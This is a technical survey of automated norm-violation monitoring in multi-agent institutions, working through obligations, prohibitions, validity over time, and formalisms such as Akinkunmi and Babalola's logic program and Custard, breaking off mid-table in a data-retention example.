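# Automated detection of norm violations in multi-agent institutions

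## Norms, institutions and monitors

Automated detection of norm violations means using software to decide, from a record of what agents did, whether they followed the rules that applied to them. The agents can be programs, robots, people or firms. Most of the theory comes from research on multi-agent systems, a branch of artificial intelligence that studies autonomous programs acting alongside one another, and borrows heavily from law, auditing and software testing. *Monitoring norms* (Dastani, Torroni and Yorke-Smith, 2018) organises the field around four questions: what monitoring is, what a monitor watches, who does the monitoring, and how. It defines monitoring as finding out whether an individual follows a set of norms.

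A sales contract might require a supplier to deliver goods within 48 hours of acknowledging the customer's payment. This general rule, which mentions no particular order or date, is a norm. Suppose the supplier acknowledges payment for order 1041 on Monday at 09:00. That dated occurrence, called the situation, triggers the norm and produces a normative token, a particular duty resting on one agent. Here, the supplier must deliver order 1041 by Wednesday at 09:00. Acknowledging payment for a second order would produce a second token from the same norm, and the supplier could honour one and breach the other. The contract software keeps a time-ordered record of events, called a trace.

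| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | Supplier acknowledges payment for order 1041 |
| Tuesday 16:20 | Order 1041 leaves the warehouse |
| Wednesday 11:40 | Customer signs for order 1041 |

A monitor is the program or agent that compares the trace with the norms and reports a verdict. Here it reports a violation, because a token existed, the supplier did not conform to it in time, and the contract was in force. If the first line of the trace, the acknowledgement, were missing, there would be no violation, because the supplier would not yet have owed anything.

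The contract is a small institution. De Vos (2025), in *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, defines an institution as a set of rules that interprets some, though not necessarily all, of an agent's actions as correct or incorrect and keeps a record through its internal state. A monitor can use this record to determine on Tuesday that a delivery is still outstanding.

Akinkunmi and Babalola (2018), in *Knowledge Representation for High-Level Norms and Violation Inference in Logic Programming*, argue against writing down each duty separately instead of stating a general norm. They object on grounds of autonomy, since an agent that receives ready-made duties does not work out its own position from a more general rule. De Brito, Hübner and Boissier (2019), in *Coupling the normative regulation with the constitutive state management*, use the term "norm instance" for the token, meaning the specific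 duty an agent gets from a norm. In their example, a norm that buyers must pay gives Bob a duty to transfer $100 and Tom a duty to deposit $50.

### Obligations, prohibitions and permissions

The three basic kinds of norm are obligations, prohibitions and permissions. OASIS's *LegalRuleML Core Specification Version 1.0* (2021), a standard format for machine-readable legal rules, has workable definitions of them. An obligation binds its bearer to a state, an act or a course of action, and the bearer violates it by failing to achieve or perform it. The bearer violates a prohibition by achieving or performing what it forbids. A permission exists where the bearer has no obligation or prohibition to the contrary.

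Nobody can violate a permission, as Governatori (2014) points out in *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes*. If the contract lets the supplier split an order into two parcels, the supplier complies by sending either one or two. A monitor still has to account for permissions, because they can cancel a ban. Suppose the contract forbids deliveries after 20:00 but allows frozen goods at any hour. A monitor that overlooks the exception will report a false violation when frozen fish arrives at 22:00. If flour arrives at 22:00, the supplier has violated the ban, not the permission. OASIS calls such an exception a strong permission and the absence of a contrary rule a weak one.

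*Business Process Full Compliance with Respect to a Set of Conditional Obligation* (2020) divides a conditional obligation into a trigger, a requirement and a deadline. For the supplier, the trigger is the acknowledged payment, the requirement is delivery, and the deadline is 48 hours later. This is an achievement obligation, which is fulfilled by meeting the requirement once before the deadline, whereas a maintenance obligation needs the requirement to hold throughout. If the contract also says that the van must stay below 5°C from loading until delivery, half an hour above that temperature violates the obligation.

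Governatori gives the difference an exact form. Let a duty *o* be in force from step *n* to step *m* of a trace, and let *State(k)* be the set of facts that hold after step *k*. Then:

- an achievement obligation is in violation if *o* is missing from *State(k)* for **every** *k* from *n* to *m*;
- a maintenance obligation is in violation if *o* is missing from *State(k)* for **at least one** *k* from *n* to *m*.

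So a monitor can report the warm van straight away, but the late parcel only becomes a violation when the deadline passes. Until then, the supplier may have done nothing and still be within the rules.

Two further choices in encoding a rule are easy to miss and change verdicts. The first is whether early performance counts. The first formula above covers only the steps where the duty is in force, so it would classify a supplier who delivered on Sunday, before payment, as a violator. Governatori calls an obligation "preemptive" if earlier fulfilment is acceptable, and the check for such obligations goes back to the start of the trace. The second choice is whether a duty survives its own breach. Most customers would say that a supplier who misses Wednesday's deadline still owes them the goods, but an encoding that drops the duty at the deadline doesn't represent this remaining debt.

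### Rules about what counts as what

These checks can start only after someone has defined what counts as a delivery or an acknowledgement of payment. For example, a rule might specify whether a parcel left with a neighbour has been delivered, or whether an automatic e-mail acknowledges payment. Such rules are called constitutive, while rules that oblige, forbid or permit are called regulative (or prescriptive). Real contracts mix the two. *Enabling Reasoning with LegalRuleML* (2017) analyses a supplier–purchaser agreement with constitutive clauses that define its basic concepts and prescriptive clauses that govern what the supplier and the purchaser do.

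An auction example from de Brito and colleagues shows how the layers work together. Constitutive rules count a raised hand as a bid and the agent with the highest bid as the winner. A regulative norm then obliges the winner to pay. Another constitutive rule counts the winner's bank transfer as a payment, which fulfills the obligation. Because the regulative norm doesn't refer to raised hands or bank transfers, the auction house can move to electronic bidding without rewriting it.

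An agent can't violate a constitutive rule by acting differently. If only a raised hand counts as a bid in an auction, someone who nods has not made a bid, but has done nothing wrong. However, an error in this layer spreads to every layer above it. If the software classifies a head scratch as a bid, the monitor may apply the payment norm correctly and still report a violation by someone who never bid.

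### Preventing violations or detecting them

A designer who wants agents to keep a norm has two broad options: regimentation, which makes the forbidden action impossible, and enforcement, which leaves it possible and relies on detecting violations and responding to them. *Governing Governance* (2017) illustrates enforcement with a railway, where passengers should buy a ticket before boarding, those who board without one should pay a fine, and the guard should throw off anyone who refuses to pay. The second and third rules each back up the one before, and applying them requires someone to notice that the earlier rule was broken.

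Regimentation works more often in software than on railways. AMELI, a platform for running electronic institutions, places a program called a governor between each agent and the others, and the governor lets through only the actions that the rules permit. Criado, Argente and colleagues, in *Norm enforceability in Electronic Institutions*, call this mediation and distinguish it from hard-wiring, in which the designer alters the agent's mental states to suit the norms. Hard-wiring requires access to the agent's internal workings. Vázquez-Salceda, Aldewereld and Dignum (2004), in *Norms in Multiagent Systems*, assume that the institution lacks this access and can neither see nor control the goals of outside agents. They argue that preventing violations requires full control over the agent, and that an institution without such control has to define violations and handle them.

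Even where blocking is possible, it can be a mistake. *Governing Governance* mentions a driver who has to exceed the speed limit in an emergency, and Criado and colleagues note that agents sometimes ignore a norm to make the organisation work better. Blocking also works for bans but not for duties. A warehouse system can refuse to release an unpaid order, but filtering messages can't make a van arrive by Wednesday morning. Some designs therefore combine methods. One reviewed by Criado and colleagues blocks forbidden access to the organisation and uses sanctions to enforce obligations.

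De Vos describes a fundamental tension between agents, which have their own objectives, and organisations, which exist to regulate. Dastani and colleagues argue that agents' autonomy makes monitoring necessary in multi-agent systems, because a system that cannot rule out every violation in advance has to be checked for violations.

### What the record contains

A monitor checks a trace, which never records everything that happened. Most monitors handle the missing information with the closed-world assumption that whatever is not in the record did not happen. For instance, de Brito and colleagues evaluate the conditions of their norms this way.

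Assuming that unrecorded events did not happen causes different errors for different norms. If the driver hands over the parcel on time but forgets to scan it, the monitor finds no delivery and reports a violation that didn't happen. If the van's thermometer fails to log a warm half-hour, the monitor finds no breach and clears a supplier who is at fault. If the acknowledgement of payment is missing, no token arises, and the monitor has nothing to check.

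Some norms concern events that the institution never logs. Criado and colleagues encountered this problem in mWater, an electronic market for water rights modelled on Spanish rules. A government norm requires the parties to a transfer to register it within fifteen days of signing, and a local norm makes those same parties responsible for starting the registration. If neither does so, the seller may keep drawing water that now belongs to someone else, and the market software does not detect the violation. The proposed remedy is a grievance procedure that lets a neighbour who notices raise the matter within the institution.

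Companies already check logs on a large scale. This is called process mining, and its vocabulary overlaps confusingly with that of norm monitoring. *Context-Aware Compliance Checking* (van der Werf, Verbeek and van der Aalst, 2012) describes the event logs used in process mining, where each entry records an activity, the case it belongs to, the time, and who did it. The entries for each case form a trace. In process mining, conformance checking compares these traces with a model of the procedure, typically a diagram of which steps may follow which. In this report, conformance means that an agent's recorded actions meet what a normative token requires. An agent can conform in one sense but not the other. For example, a supplier whose procedure is "acknowledge, pack, ship, deliver" may follow every step in order and still deliver three hours late. Another supplier may depart from the diagram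 by skipping the packing step without breaching a duty to anyone.

Van der Werf and colleagues use a scientific journal as their main example. One of its rules, that three different people must review each paper, is easy to test on a single trace. Another rule bars reviewers who have ever been a co-author of any of the authors. Replaying one case at a time against the procedure cannot detect violations of this rule, because the evidence lies in other papers, some of them in other journals. They therefore link the log to a wider database of authors, papers and affiliations and check the rule there.

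### Who monitors

*An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024) sorts enforcement by who carries it out: a single authority, a subset of agents acting as police, or each agent on itself. The same choice arises for monitoring. A central monitor is simple to reason about, but Dastani and colleagues warn that it is a single point of failure and a security risk, because all the information collects there. Several monitors can share the load, but this adds communication and some delay in detection. A design may also use trusted observers that only report facts to the monitor, which decides whether a norm has been violated.

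Leaving monitoring to the participants has drawbacks. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) argues that every agent's programmer must then build the monitoring in. Agents also need a reason to monitor. *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2016) proposes paying them in an internal currency, which they spend to act and earn by detecting violations. If violations are accidental, the scheme reaches an equilibrium in which agents monitor every action and no violations remain. If they are deliberate, the paper proves that perfect enforcement is impossible in equilibrium, although the designer can make the probability of a violation as close to zero as desired. If nobody ever broke the norm, monitoring would earn nothing, so agents would stop monitoring and would again have a reason to break the norm.

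### When and how the checking happens

Given a full specification of a system, an analyst can test before it runs whether any possible run would break a norm. Open systems rarely have such a specification because their agents come from outside and their code is private, so the practical choice is between checking during the run and checking afterwards. Governatori describes both for Regorous, a compliance checker for business processes. During a run, Regorous can work out after each event which obligations are in force and whether the agent has fulfilled or violated them. For an audit, it can replay the finished log through the same algorithms.

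Checking norms while the system runs leaves time to react, but some verdicts have to wait. Before its deadline, an obligation that is still open has been neither kept nor violated. The monitor also needs a clock, because no event arrives to prompt a check when a deadline is missed. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues propose that the platform send a signal when each deadline expires, so that agents don't have to check every second. For norms that take too much computation to test continuously, they suggest a mechanism like garbage collection, which runs the check at night, when the system is idle, or on a random sample.

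A later check can also use facts that were unavailable at the time. In the journal example, a control that tests for co-authorship during review will pass a reviewer whose joint paper with the author comes out a month later, but an audit the following year can detect the co-authorship.

The monitor mostly keeps track of each norm's state. In the model that de Brito and colleagues adopt, a norm specifies an agent and five conditions: one that activates the norm, one the agent must maintain, one that ends the duty, one that repairs a breach, and a time limit for the repair. In their example, a driver who starts to drive activates the duty not to cross on red, and the monitor marks the norm's token as active. If the driver parks without having crossed on red, the token becomes deactivated. If the driver runs the light, the token becomes violated. Paying a fine then deactivates it, but if the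 time limit expires first, it becomes failed.

Few working monitors existed when Dastani and colleagues surveyed the field. In most architectures, the monitor was an abstract facility that designers seldom implemented. Influential architectures, including AMELI, often lacked even a well-defined logic for it.

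## University rules as a logic program: the three conditions for a violation

Akinkunmi and Babalola present a full logic for a monitor and apply it mostly to university rules. Teachers must arrive on time, students must register within a month of the start of the semester, and candidates may not enter an examination more than thirty minutes after it begins. Each rule becomes a clause in a logic program, which is a list of statements of the form "A if B". An interpreter derives A whenever it can establish B. Seven further axioms determine who conformed and who did not.

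A violation occurs only when a normative token exists, the agent has failed to conform to it, and the norm was valid with respect to the situation that triggered it.

### From a general rule to one teacher's duty

Akinkunmi and Babalola write every token as a relation with five places:

`NormPos(agent, duty, situation, time constraint, norm identifier)`

The duty is a type of action inside `obl` for an obligation or `pro` for a prohibition. A negated prohibition is a permission. The situation might be Monday's nine o'clock class. The time constraint relates the time of the action to the time of the situation, and the identifier names the general norm behind the token.

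The rule on punctual teachers has the name OB101. In slightly simplified notation it reads:

```
NormPos(a, obl(arrive-at(v)), s, c, OB101)  if
    s is the occurring of a class e,
    v is the venue of e, and
    a has the role of teacher in s

where c = and( ge(E, B), le(E, B+10) )
```

Suppose the university's database lists a class in room R12 from 9:00 to 10:00 on Monday 7 March, with Dr Bello as the teacher. The interpreter matches these facts against the conditions after "if", substituting Bello for *a*, R12 for *v* and this class for *s*. It then derives a token under which Bello must arrive at R12 within the time limits *c*. If Bello also teaches on Tuesday, that class yields a second token with the same name, OB101, but a different situation.

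In this scheme, a situation is a state of affairs that lasts for a stretch of time. Akinkunmi and Babalola adapt the idea from Schubert, along with the distinction between a fact that merely holds in a situation and one that describes it completely. The class completely describes the situation in OB101, so the only other facts in that situation are those the class implies, such as the presence of exactly one teacher and at least one student. Snow falling during the same hour would belong to a different situation, which may trigger a different norm.

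A rule can also depend on a second situation. The semester triggers OB102, the registration norm, but only if it falls within the period when the agent is a student. The rule's conditions also exempt suspended students, so they never receive a token.

Much of the paper's argument depends on the name in the fifth place. The name lets the monitor tell Bello which rule she broke, which Akinkunmi and Babalola think a well-meaning agent needs to know to become more law-abiding. The university also needs the name to record dates for the rule, such as when it was repealed. Akinkunmi and Babalola call the technique rule reification, meaning that the rule becomes an object that other statements can mention.

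### Comparing the action's time with the situation's

A time constraint compares the beginning (B) or end (E) of the action with the beginning or end of the situation. The first letter refers to the action and the second to the situation. So `ge(E, B)` requires the action to end at or after the beginning of the situation, and `le(E, B+10)` requires it to end no more than ten minutes after the situation begins. OB101 combines both constraints, so Bello's action must end between 9:00 and 9:10 inclusive.

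A few recursive rules test such constraints. A joint constraint holds if both of its parts hold, an alternative holds if either part does, and each basic constraint becomes an ordinary comparison of clock times. If *j* is the interval of the arrival and *k* the interval of the class, OB101's constraint comes down to:

begin(*k*) ≤ end(*j*) ≤ begin(*k*) + 10

When an action takes time, it matters whether a deadline applies to its start or its end. One of the paper's norms obliges a robot to start sweeping snow after the snow stops and no more than four time units later. If a time unit is a minute, a robot that starts after three minutes and works for an hour complies. If the deadline applied to the end of the sweeping, the robot would have to finish within four minutes of the snow stopping.

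Shams, De Vos and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)*, meet the same ambiguity in a planner for earthquake relief. Building a shelter takes four time units, and a norm forbids it within three units of detecting shocks. Under their definition, it is unclear whether an agent violates the norm by starting to build in that period or must also finish. Akinkunmi and Babalola's notation requires whoever encodes the norm to settle this by writing B or E. Shams and colleagues also give each violation a numerical penalty, which NormPos lacks, so that an agent can weigh a breach against its goals. Their norms have no names and no dates of enactment or repeal.

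### Validity, conformance and violation

The treatment of validity goes back to *Time and norms* (Hernandez Marin and Sartor, 1999), which extends the event calculus, a logic for reasoning about events and the conditions they start and end. According to Akinkunmi and Babalola, *Time and norms* distinguishes a norm's internal time from its external time. The internal time is the interval in which the agent has to act, here 9:00 to 9:10 on Monday. The external time is the interval in which the norm belongs to the university's code, perhaps from 2010 until it is repealed.

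One axiom connects the two. It defines when a norm *n* is valid with respect to a situation *s*:

```
Validwrt(n, s)  if
    Enact(n, t)  ∧  t ≤ begin(s)  ∧
    ¬∃t′ ( t ≤ t′ ≤ end(s)  ∧  Repeal(n, t′) )
```

In words, the authority enacted the norm no later than the start of the situation and did not repeal it before the situation was over. The paper's example is the British rule that gave citizenship to anyone born in the United Kingdom, with 1950 and 1981 as its dates of enactment and repeal. A birth in 1975 falls under the rule, and a birth in 1985 does not. (Whether a higher law makes the norm itself unlawful is another matter, which these dates cannot settle.)

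The verdicts need one more ingredient. Let `Done(a, x, s, c)` mean that agent *a* performed an action of type *x* at a time that satisfies *c* relative to *s*. This is shorthand for three conditions that the paper spells out each time. The four main axioms are then:

```
Obligations
Conform(a, n, s)  if  NormPos(a, obl(x), s, c, n) ∧ Validwrt(n, s) ∧  Done(a, x, s, c)
Violate(a, n, s)  if  NormPos(a, obl(x), s, c, n) ∧ Validwrt(n, s) ∧ ¬Done(a, x, s, c)

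Prohibitions
Conform(a, n, s)  if  NormPos(a, pro(x), s, c, n) ∧ Validwrt(n, s) ∧ ¬Done(a, x, s, c)
Violate(a, n, s)  if  NormPos(a, pro(x), s, c, n) ∧ Validwrt(n, s) ∧  Done(a, x, s, c)
```

An agent conforms to an obligation by performing at least one suitable action within the window, and violates it if the record contains no such action. An agent violates a prohibition by performing at least one such action within the window, and conforms to it if the record contains none. The remaining two axioms cover permissions, which an agent conforms to whatever it does.

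The original version of the last axiom mistakenly uses different variables for the agent under the ban and the agent who acted. The two variables should be the same. A program that ran the axiom as written would report a violation if a porter entered an examination hall that was closed only to late candidates.

The verdict `Violate(a, n, s)` specifies an agent, a norm and a situation. Akinkunmi and Babalola defend this form because they find it more informative to report that Mr X broke the promptness rule for the CSC777 class on 1 April 2016 than to report that he failed to be at a lecture theatre between 10:00 and 10:10 that day.

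### A nine o'clock class

Suppose the university enacted OB101 in 2010 and has not repealed it. For Bello's class on Monday, the axioms give these verdicts:

| Bello's arrival | At or after 9:00? | By 9:10? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:07 | Yes | Yes | Conforms |
| 9:12 | Yes | No | Violation |
| None | – | – | Violation |

Changing either of two facts about the 9:12 arrival would remove the violation. If the university had assigned the class to Dr Eze, the conditions of OB101 would not match Bello, so she would have no token and could arrive at 9:12 or stay at home without violating anything. If the class were still Bello's but she had arrived at 9:07, the record would contain a suitable action and the verdict would change to conformance.

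Suppose instead that the university repealed OB101 on 1 March. The interpreter can still derive Bello's token, because the clause is still in the program, but OB101 fails the validity test, so there is no violation. An arrival at 9:07 would not count as conformance either, since the conformance axiom also requires a valid norm. This seems right, because nobody can obey or break a repealed rule.

The table shows the same verdict for the teacher who was two minutes late and the teacher who never came, although the two cases differ for the students waiting in R12. OB101 does not specify whether Bello still owes them a class after 9:10. *Characterising Deadlines in Temporal Modal Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Hulstijn and colleagues, 2007) classifies deadlines partly by whether the obligation persists after the deadline. To represent a duty that persists here, the university would need a second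 norm that takes effect when the first is breached.

Akinkunmi and Babalola work through their rules on paper. They report no test on a real log and no comparison with human verdicts, so the case for the formalism rests on how it handles examples, which is a good reason to try more of them.

### Analysis: where the axioms go wrong

The following cases come from applying the axioms by hand. Akinkunmi and Babalola do not discuss these verdicts.

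Bello arrives at 8:55, sets up the projector and starts teaching at nine. Her arrival ends before the class begins, so it fails `ge(E, B)`. The record contains no later arrival, so the program reports a violation. No university would want that, but deleting `ge(E, B)` makes things worse, because her arrival in R12 the previous Thursday would then satisfy Monday's duty.

OB101 should accept some early arrivals, but not all of them, which would make it fully preemptive. The smallest repair is to move the lower limit to `ge(E, B−15)`, which accepts arrivals from 8:45. The notation already permits this because a displacement can be any integer. Bello would still violate the norm if she taught in R12 from eight to nine and stayed in the room, since she would never arrive for the second class. For that case, the norm should only require her to be in the room by 9:10.

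A more serious problem is that the obligation axiom does not check whether the deadline has passed. Suppose the monitor runs its query at 9:03, before Bello has arrived. A token exists, the norm is valid, and the record contains no suitable arrival, so the program reports a violation seven minutes before the deadline. When Bello arrives at 9:07, the same query returns conformance. A monitor that ran these axioms live would raise a false alarm for every duty that was still open.

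Hashmi, Governatori and Wynn (2014), in *Modeling Obligations with Event-Calculus*, derive a violation only when a special deadline event occurs while the duty is still in force and unfulfilled. For Akinkunmi and Babalola's axiom, it is enough to add the time of the query, *now*, and one further condition:

```
¬∃j ( begin(j) ≥ now  ∧  Satisfy-Cons(j, timeS(s), c) )
```

`Satisfy-Cons` is the paper's test for time constraints, and `timeS(s)` is the interval of the situation. The condition holds when nothing the agent could start from now on would be in time. At 9:03 the monitor reports no violation, because an arrival at 9:05 would be in time. At 9:11 it reports a violation, because any arrival would be too late. The same condition works for the robot sweeper. A duty to perform one long action, such as teaching until the class ends, would also need an exception for an action already under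 way.

The axiom for conforming to a prohibition has the opposite fault. Ten minutes into an examination, the program already reports that every candidate has obeyed the ban on late entry, although one may walk in half an hour later. The condition above would delay that report too, but applying it here exposes an error in the norm. The constraint covers any arrival more than thirty minutes after the start, with no upper limit. A candidate who enters the same hall for another examination on Wednesday therefore breaks Monday's ban, and the monitor can never confirm that anyone kept it. Adding `le(E, E)` fixes both problems by ending the ban when the examination ends.

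The registration norm has a smaller gap. It applies only if the semester falls "within" the agent's period as a student, and the paper's definition of "within" excludes equal intervals. An exchange student who enrols for exactly one semester therefore has no duty to register. The `Subinterval` relation, which Akinkunmi and Babalola already use in their norm on confidential documents, would close this gap.

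#### Repeal at an awkward moment

The validity test checks whether a norm is valid for the whole situation, rather than at the time when the agent has to act. The difference hardly matters for a short class, but it does for a semester. Suppose the semester runs from 5 September to 16 December, and a student called Musa misses the 5 October registration deadline. From 6 October, the program reports a violation. On 12 December, the university repeals OB102. Because the repeal falls within the semester, under the test the norm was never valid for that semester. The program no longer counts Musa as having violated the norm, or the students who registered on time as having conformed to it.

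The robot sweeper example shows the opposite error. If the snow stops at 14:00 and the time units are minutes, the robot must start by 14:04, but the city repeals the norm at 14:02. Because the norm was in force when the situation ended at 14:00, the validity test still succeeds after the repeal. If the robot hasn't started by 14:04, the program finds a violation, even though the city repealed the norm two minutes before the deadline.

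Either outcome could be a sensible policy, since a university may want to grant an amnesty and a city may want duties that have already arisen to survive repeal. Under the axiom, the outcome depends on whether the situation outlasts the deadline, not on what either authority intended. The paper's wording is also inconsistent, because its introduction calls for testing validity at the time of the violation, while the later section tests it at the time the condition held.

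The repair depends on the policy. If duties should survive repeal, replacing `end(s)` with `begin(s)` is enough, and both Musa and the robot remain in violation. If repeal should release agents from duties still open, the test should run up to the last moment the agent could have complied. That moment is 5 October for Musa, who is still in violation, and 14:04 for the robot, which is not. For a prohibition, the test should stop at the time of the forbidden action. Otherwise, a repeal later the same afternoon would clear a candidate who had already broken the rule.

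*Variants of Temporal Defeasible Logics for Modelling Norm Modifications* (Governatori, Rotolo and colleagues, 2007) had already presented a logic that made this choice explicit. The logic gives separate times to a rule's condition, its effect and the rule itself. It distinguishes changes that leave a rule's earlier conclusions in place from changes that block those conclusions too, such as annulment, which removes a law as if it had never existed.

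They also show why annulment is hard to compute. Suppose one rule derives *b* from *a*, and a second derives *c* from *b*. If the legislature later annuls the first rule, blocking *b* is not enough, because *c* has already been derived. For example, a missed registration might lead to a late fee, and the fee to exclusion from the examinations. If the registration rule were annulled and the fee cancelled, Musa would still be excluded unless the program followed the whole chain. Governatori and Rotolo (2008), in *Changing Legal Systems*, extend defeasible logic to cover both annulment and abrogation, the ordinary ending of a law.

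A monitor also has to track the date from whose standpoint someone asks about the rules. In an example from Governatori and colleagues, an authority annuls a 2001 law in 2005. A search made from the standpoint of 2007 for the laws in force in 2001 will not find it, but the same search made from the standpoint of 2001 will. A monitor may need to keep records that give both answers, because an agent accused of a breach in 2001 might want to show how the rules looked at the time, while its accuser might want to apply the corrected version.

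### The case against earlier formalisms

Akinkunmi and Babalola divide earlier work into low-level and high-level norms. A low-level norm specifies an action and a time, so only the clock can trigger it. A high-level norm also describes the condition that creates the duty. It is easy to write "No parking between 10 am and 5 pm" as a low-level norm, but hard to write a ban on parking from the moment it starts raining until fifteen minutes after it stops, because nobody knows those times in advance. So besides their objection about autonomy, they object that many real rules do not fit the low-level form.

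Akinkunmi and Babalola's main low-level example is Stratulat, Clerin-Debart and Enjalbert (2001), in *Temporal reasoning*, who reduce duties to constraints on time and implement the result as a logic program. An obligation consists of an agent, a type of action and an interval. If the interval has passed and the agent has not acted, the program infers a violation at that later time. Akinkunmi and Babalola call this flawed because they think a violation belongs to circumstances and not to a moment. They have a point about what a useful report should contain, but Stratulat and colleagues avoid the premature verdict at 9:03 by waiting for the interval to end before they infer anything. A monitor can name the class in its verdict and still check the time before issuing it.

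Akinkunmi and Babalola also criticize the deadline-only obligation that King and colleagues used in 2017, which pairs an action with the time by which the agent must perform it. They object that an old action can discharge a new duty. If a garage has to repair a car within four days of its arrival, and the database still contains last year's repair of the same car, a program that checks only the deadline will count the duty as fulfilled. Tying the repair to a particular visit, with a lower time limit as well as an upper one, prevents this. However, a lower limit causes a problem when a teacher arrives before it, at 8:55.

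The first high-level formalism they criticise is that of Governatori, Rotolo and Sartor's *Temporalised Normative Positions in Defeasible Logic* (2005). Its rules have the form "if the condition holds at time *t*, the effect holds at *t* plus or minus *k*". For the supplier with 48 hours to deliver, the program can derive a duty to supply order 1041 by a certain hour and detect a breach of that duty, but the result does not include the general norm that the supplier broke. A rule with two time points also cannot easily express a duty to act ten minutes before an event's scheduled end, because an event has both a start and an end.

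The complaint about two time points is fair, but the stronger claim, that a norm written as an implication cannot have an identity, goes too far. By 2007 Governatori and colleagues were labelling every rule, and their logic allows other rules to modify a labelled one. Akinkunmi and Babalola go further by carrying the norm's name into the token and from there into the verdict, whereas a reader of the labelled logic would have to go back through the proof to find the rule responsible. Defeasible logic is better at exceptions, because it can rank one rule above another or let a rule block a conclusion without supporting the opposite one. In the university program, every exception has to be written into the norm's own conditions, as the one for suspended students is.

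The other high-level approach that Akinkunmi and Babalola criticize is in *Executable Specification of Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Artikis and Sergot, 2008), which uses the event calculus to encode NetBill, a protocol for buying and selling digital goods. They object that actions in the event calculus are instantaneous, so sweeping has to be represented as a start and a stop, and that the norms have no names. The second objection holds for the part of the encoding that records violations, which stores only an agent and the role in which it broke some rule.

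Artikis and Sergot's encoding is stronger in other respects. Accepting a quote creates a duty to pay, and only a payment of at least the agreed price, made while the duty exists, can discharge it. A timeout event marks the deadline, when the program checks whether the duty is still open. Artikis and Sergot also report a run on a sample sequence of events, while Akinkunmi and Babalola report none. A buyer accepts a quote of 23 for a book at time 22 but sends a payment of only 13 at time 28. The program does nothing until the timeout at time 32, when it finds the duty unfulfilled and removes the buyer's role as a consumer.

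Artikis and Sergot, however, assume that the rules do not change while the system is running. Their encoding therefore does not cover a repeal in the middle of a transaction, and the third condition for a violation does not arise. They also leave out transaction numbers to keep the example short, but note that a full version would need them to distinguish several purchases by one buyer. NormPos uses the named situation to make this distinction.

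Akinkunmi and Babalola concede that contradictions are easier to find among low-level norms. Suppose OB101 obliges Bello to arrive at R12 between 9:00 and 9:10 on Monday, and a safety order forbids anyone to enter the building between 8:50 and 9:15. A program only has to compare the times if both duties are written as actions and intervals, whereas with the general rules alone it would have to work out whether a class and a safety order could ever coincide. Akinkunmi and Babalola conclude that a mechanism should convert high-level norms into low-level ones when needed, but they do not build it. The conversion is mostly arithmetic for a token whose situation has already begun, because the start of the class fixes the window, but it is much harder for classes that nobody has scheduled yet.

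### Custard: violations as database queries

Two years earlier, Chopra and Singh (2016) had reached a similar goal using databases. They designed Custard, a language for writing norms over tables of recorded events, in which every event has a key and a timestamp. A compiler turns each norm into database queries, one for each stage the norm can reach, such as "created", "discharged" or "violated". To find violations, an agent runs the "violated" query and gets back a list of cases.

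Chopra and Singh's main example is an online store for health records. When a patient signs up, the provider commits itself to authorising any third party to whom the patient grants access, within a day of the grant. Third parties that obtain the data may not forward it. If *c* is the event that creates a norm, *r* the event that brings it into effect and *u* the event that the norm concerns, violations take these forms:

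- a commitment is in violation if *c* and *r* have occurred and *u* has failed to occur in its interval;
- a prohibition is in violation if *c*, *r* and *u* have all occurred.

These correspond to Akinkunmi and Babalola's two violation axioms, with *c* and *r* in place of the situation. Norms in Custard also have names, and one norm can refer to violations of another. In the example, the provider must declare a third party "out of compliance" if that party breaks the ban on forwarding more than twice in a year. Akinkunmi and Babalola describe their kind of violation inference as new in the literature, but Custard already derived violations of named, general norms and returned the particular case in which each had occurred, which weakens their claim.

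Custard also solves the problem of the missing clock. Chopra and Singh consider a query at time 50 about an event that has until time 100 to occur. Reporting at 50 that the event failed to occur would be premature, because it might still occur at 55. They therefore give a missed deadline the time of the deadline itself, and their queries return only what happened before the present. In a Custard version of OB101, Bello's failure to arrive would be dated 9:10, so a query at 9:03 would not return it. They prove that once a query has returned a violation, no later event can remove it. The university axioms lack this property, because either Bello's arrival at 9:07 or the repeal of OB102 in December can cancel a violation.

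Whether an early arrival counts as a violation depends on how the norm is written. If the interval for the arrival opens at nine, arriving at 8:55 is a violation in Custard too. But the lower limit is optional, and leaving it out is safer than in the university program because keys link each event to its case. Thursday's arrival would carry the key of Thursday's class and could not discharge Monday's duty. The difficulty is now in record-keeping, because someone has to enter which class each arrival was for.

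The compiler works and spares people a tedious job. In the health example, the query for fulfilled authorisations has several layers of nested subqueries, and Chopra and Singh consider it practically impossible to write by hand. They don't report testing the compiler on a real provider's data. At the time, every query applied to the present, and they were still working on a version that supported queries about earlier dates.

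Custard does not test validity. Its norms have no dates of enactment or repeal, so a query treats every norm as if it had always been in force. An institution that changes its rules would have to add a table of those dates, check each case against it, and decide, like the university, which moment should count.

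## Encoding real regulations: EU data retention and Australian telecoms complaints

A rule that someone enacted and nobody has repealed passes the university program's validity test, but it can still be unlawful. One example is the EU's Data Retention Directive, issued in 2006 to make communications companies keep metadata, such as the time and place of a phone call, for criminal investigations. The United Kingdom implemented it in 2009 through its Data Retention Regulations. In 2014 the Court of Justice annulled the directive because it conflicted with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

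King, De Vos and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Multi-level Governance Compliance Checking*, turned this conflict into a logic program with three levels of institution, from the UK regulations up through the directive to the Charter. The program runs the rules on an invented sequence of events and detects faults by a legislator rather than a phone company. Regorous, the checker for business processes, also works on imagined runs. Its main trial examined an Australian telecoms company's complaint-handling procedures.

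### Events, powers and deadlines

Each of the three institutions keeps its own record of events and lasting facts. A lasting fact, such as Ada's consent to the storage of her data, stays in the record until some event ends it. Constitutive rules give the events a legal meaning. They have the form "A counts as B in context C", which King and colleagues take from the philosopher John Searle. In the Charter's institution, for example, storing someone's metadata counts as storing personal data, which counts as non-consensual processing if the person has not consented.

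An event also needs power to affect an institution. Phone companies in many countries may store the same kind of data, but only those located in the UK have the power to affect the UK's institution by doing so. An action without this power leaves the institution's record unchanged, so it cannot fulfil or breach any of the institution's norms.

King and colleagues write an obligation as `obl(aim, deadline)` and a prohibition as `pro(aim, deadline)`. If a police officer called Charles asks an internet provider for Ada's data, the UK regulations give the provider a month to hand it over:

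```
obl(provideData(isp, charles, ada), time(m1))
```

The verdict depends on which comes first, the aim or the deadline:

| Norm | Aim comes first | Deadline comes first | Both at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Discharged | Violated | Discharged |
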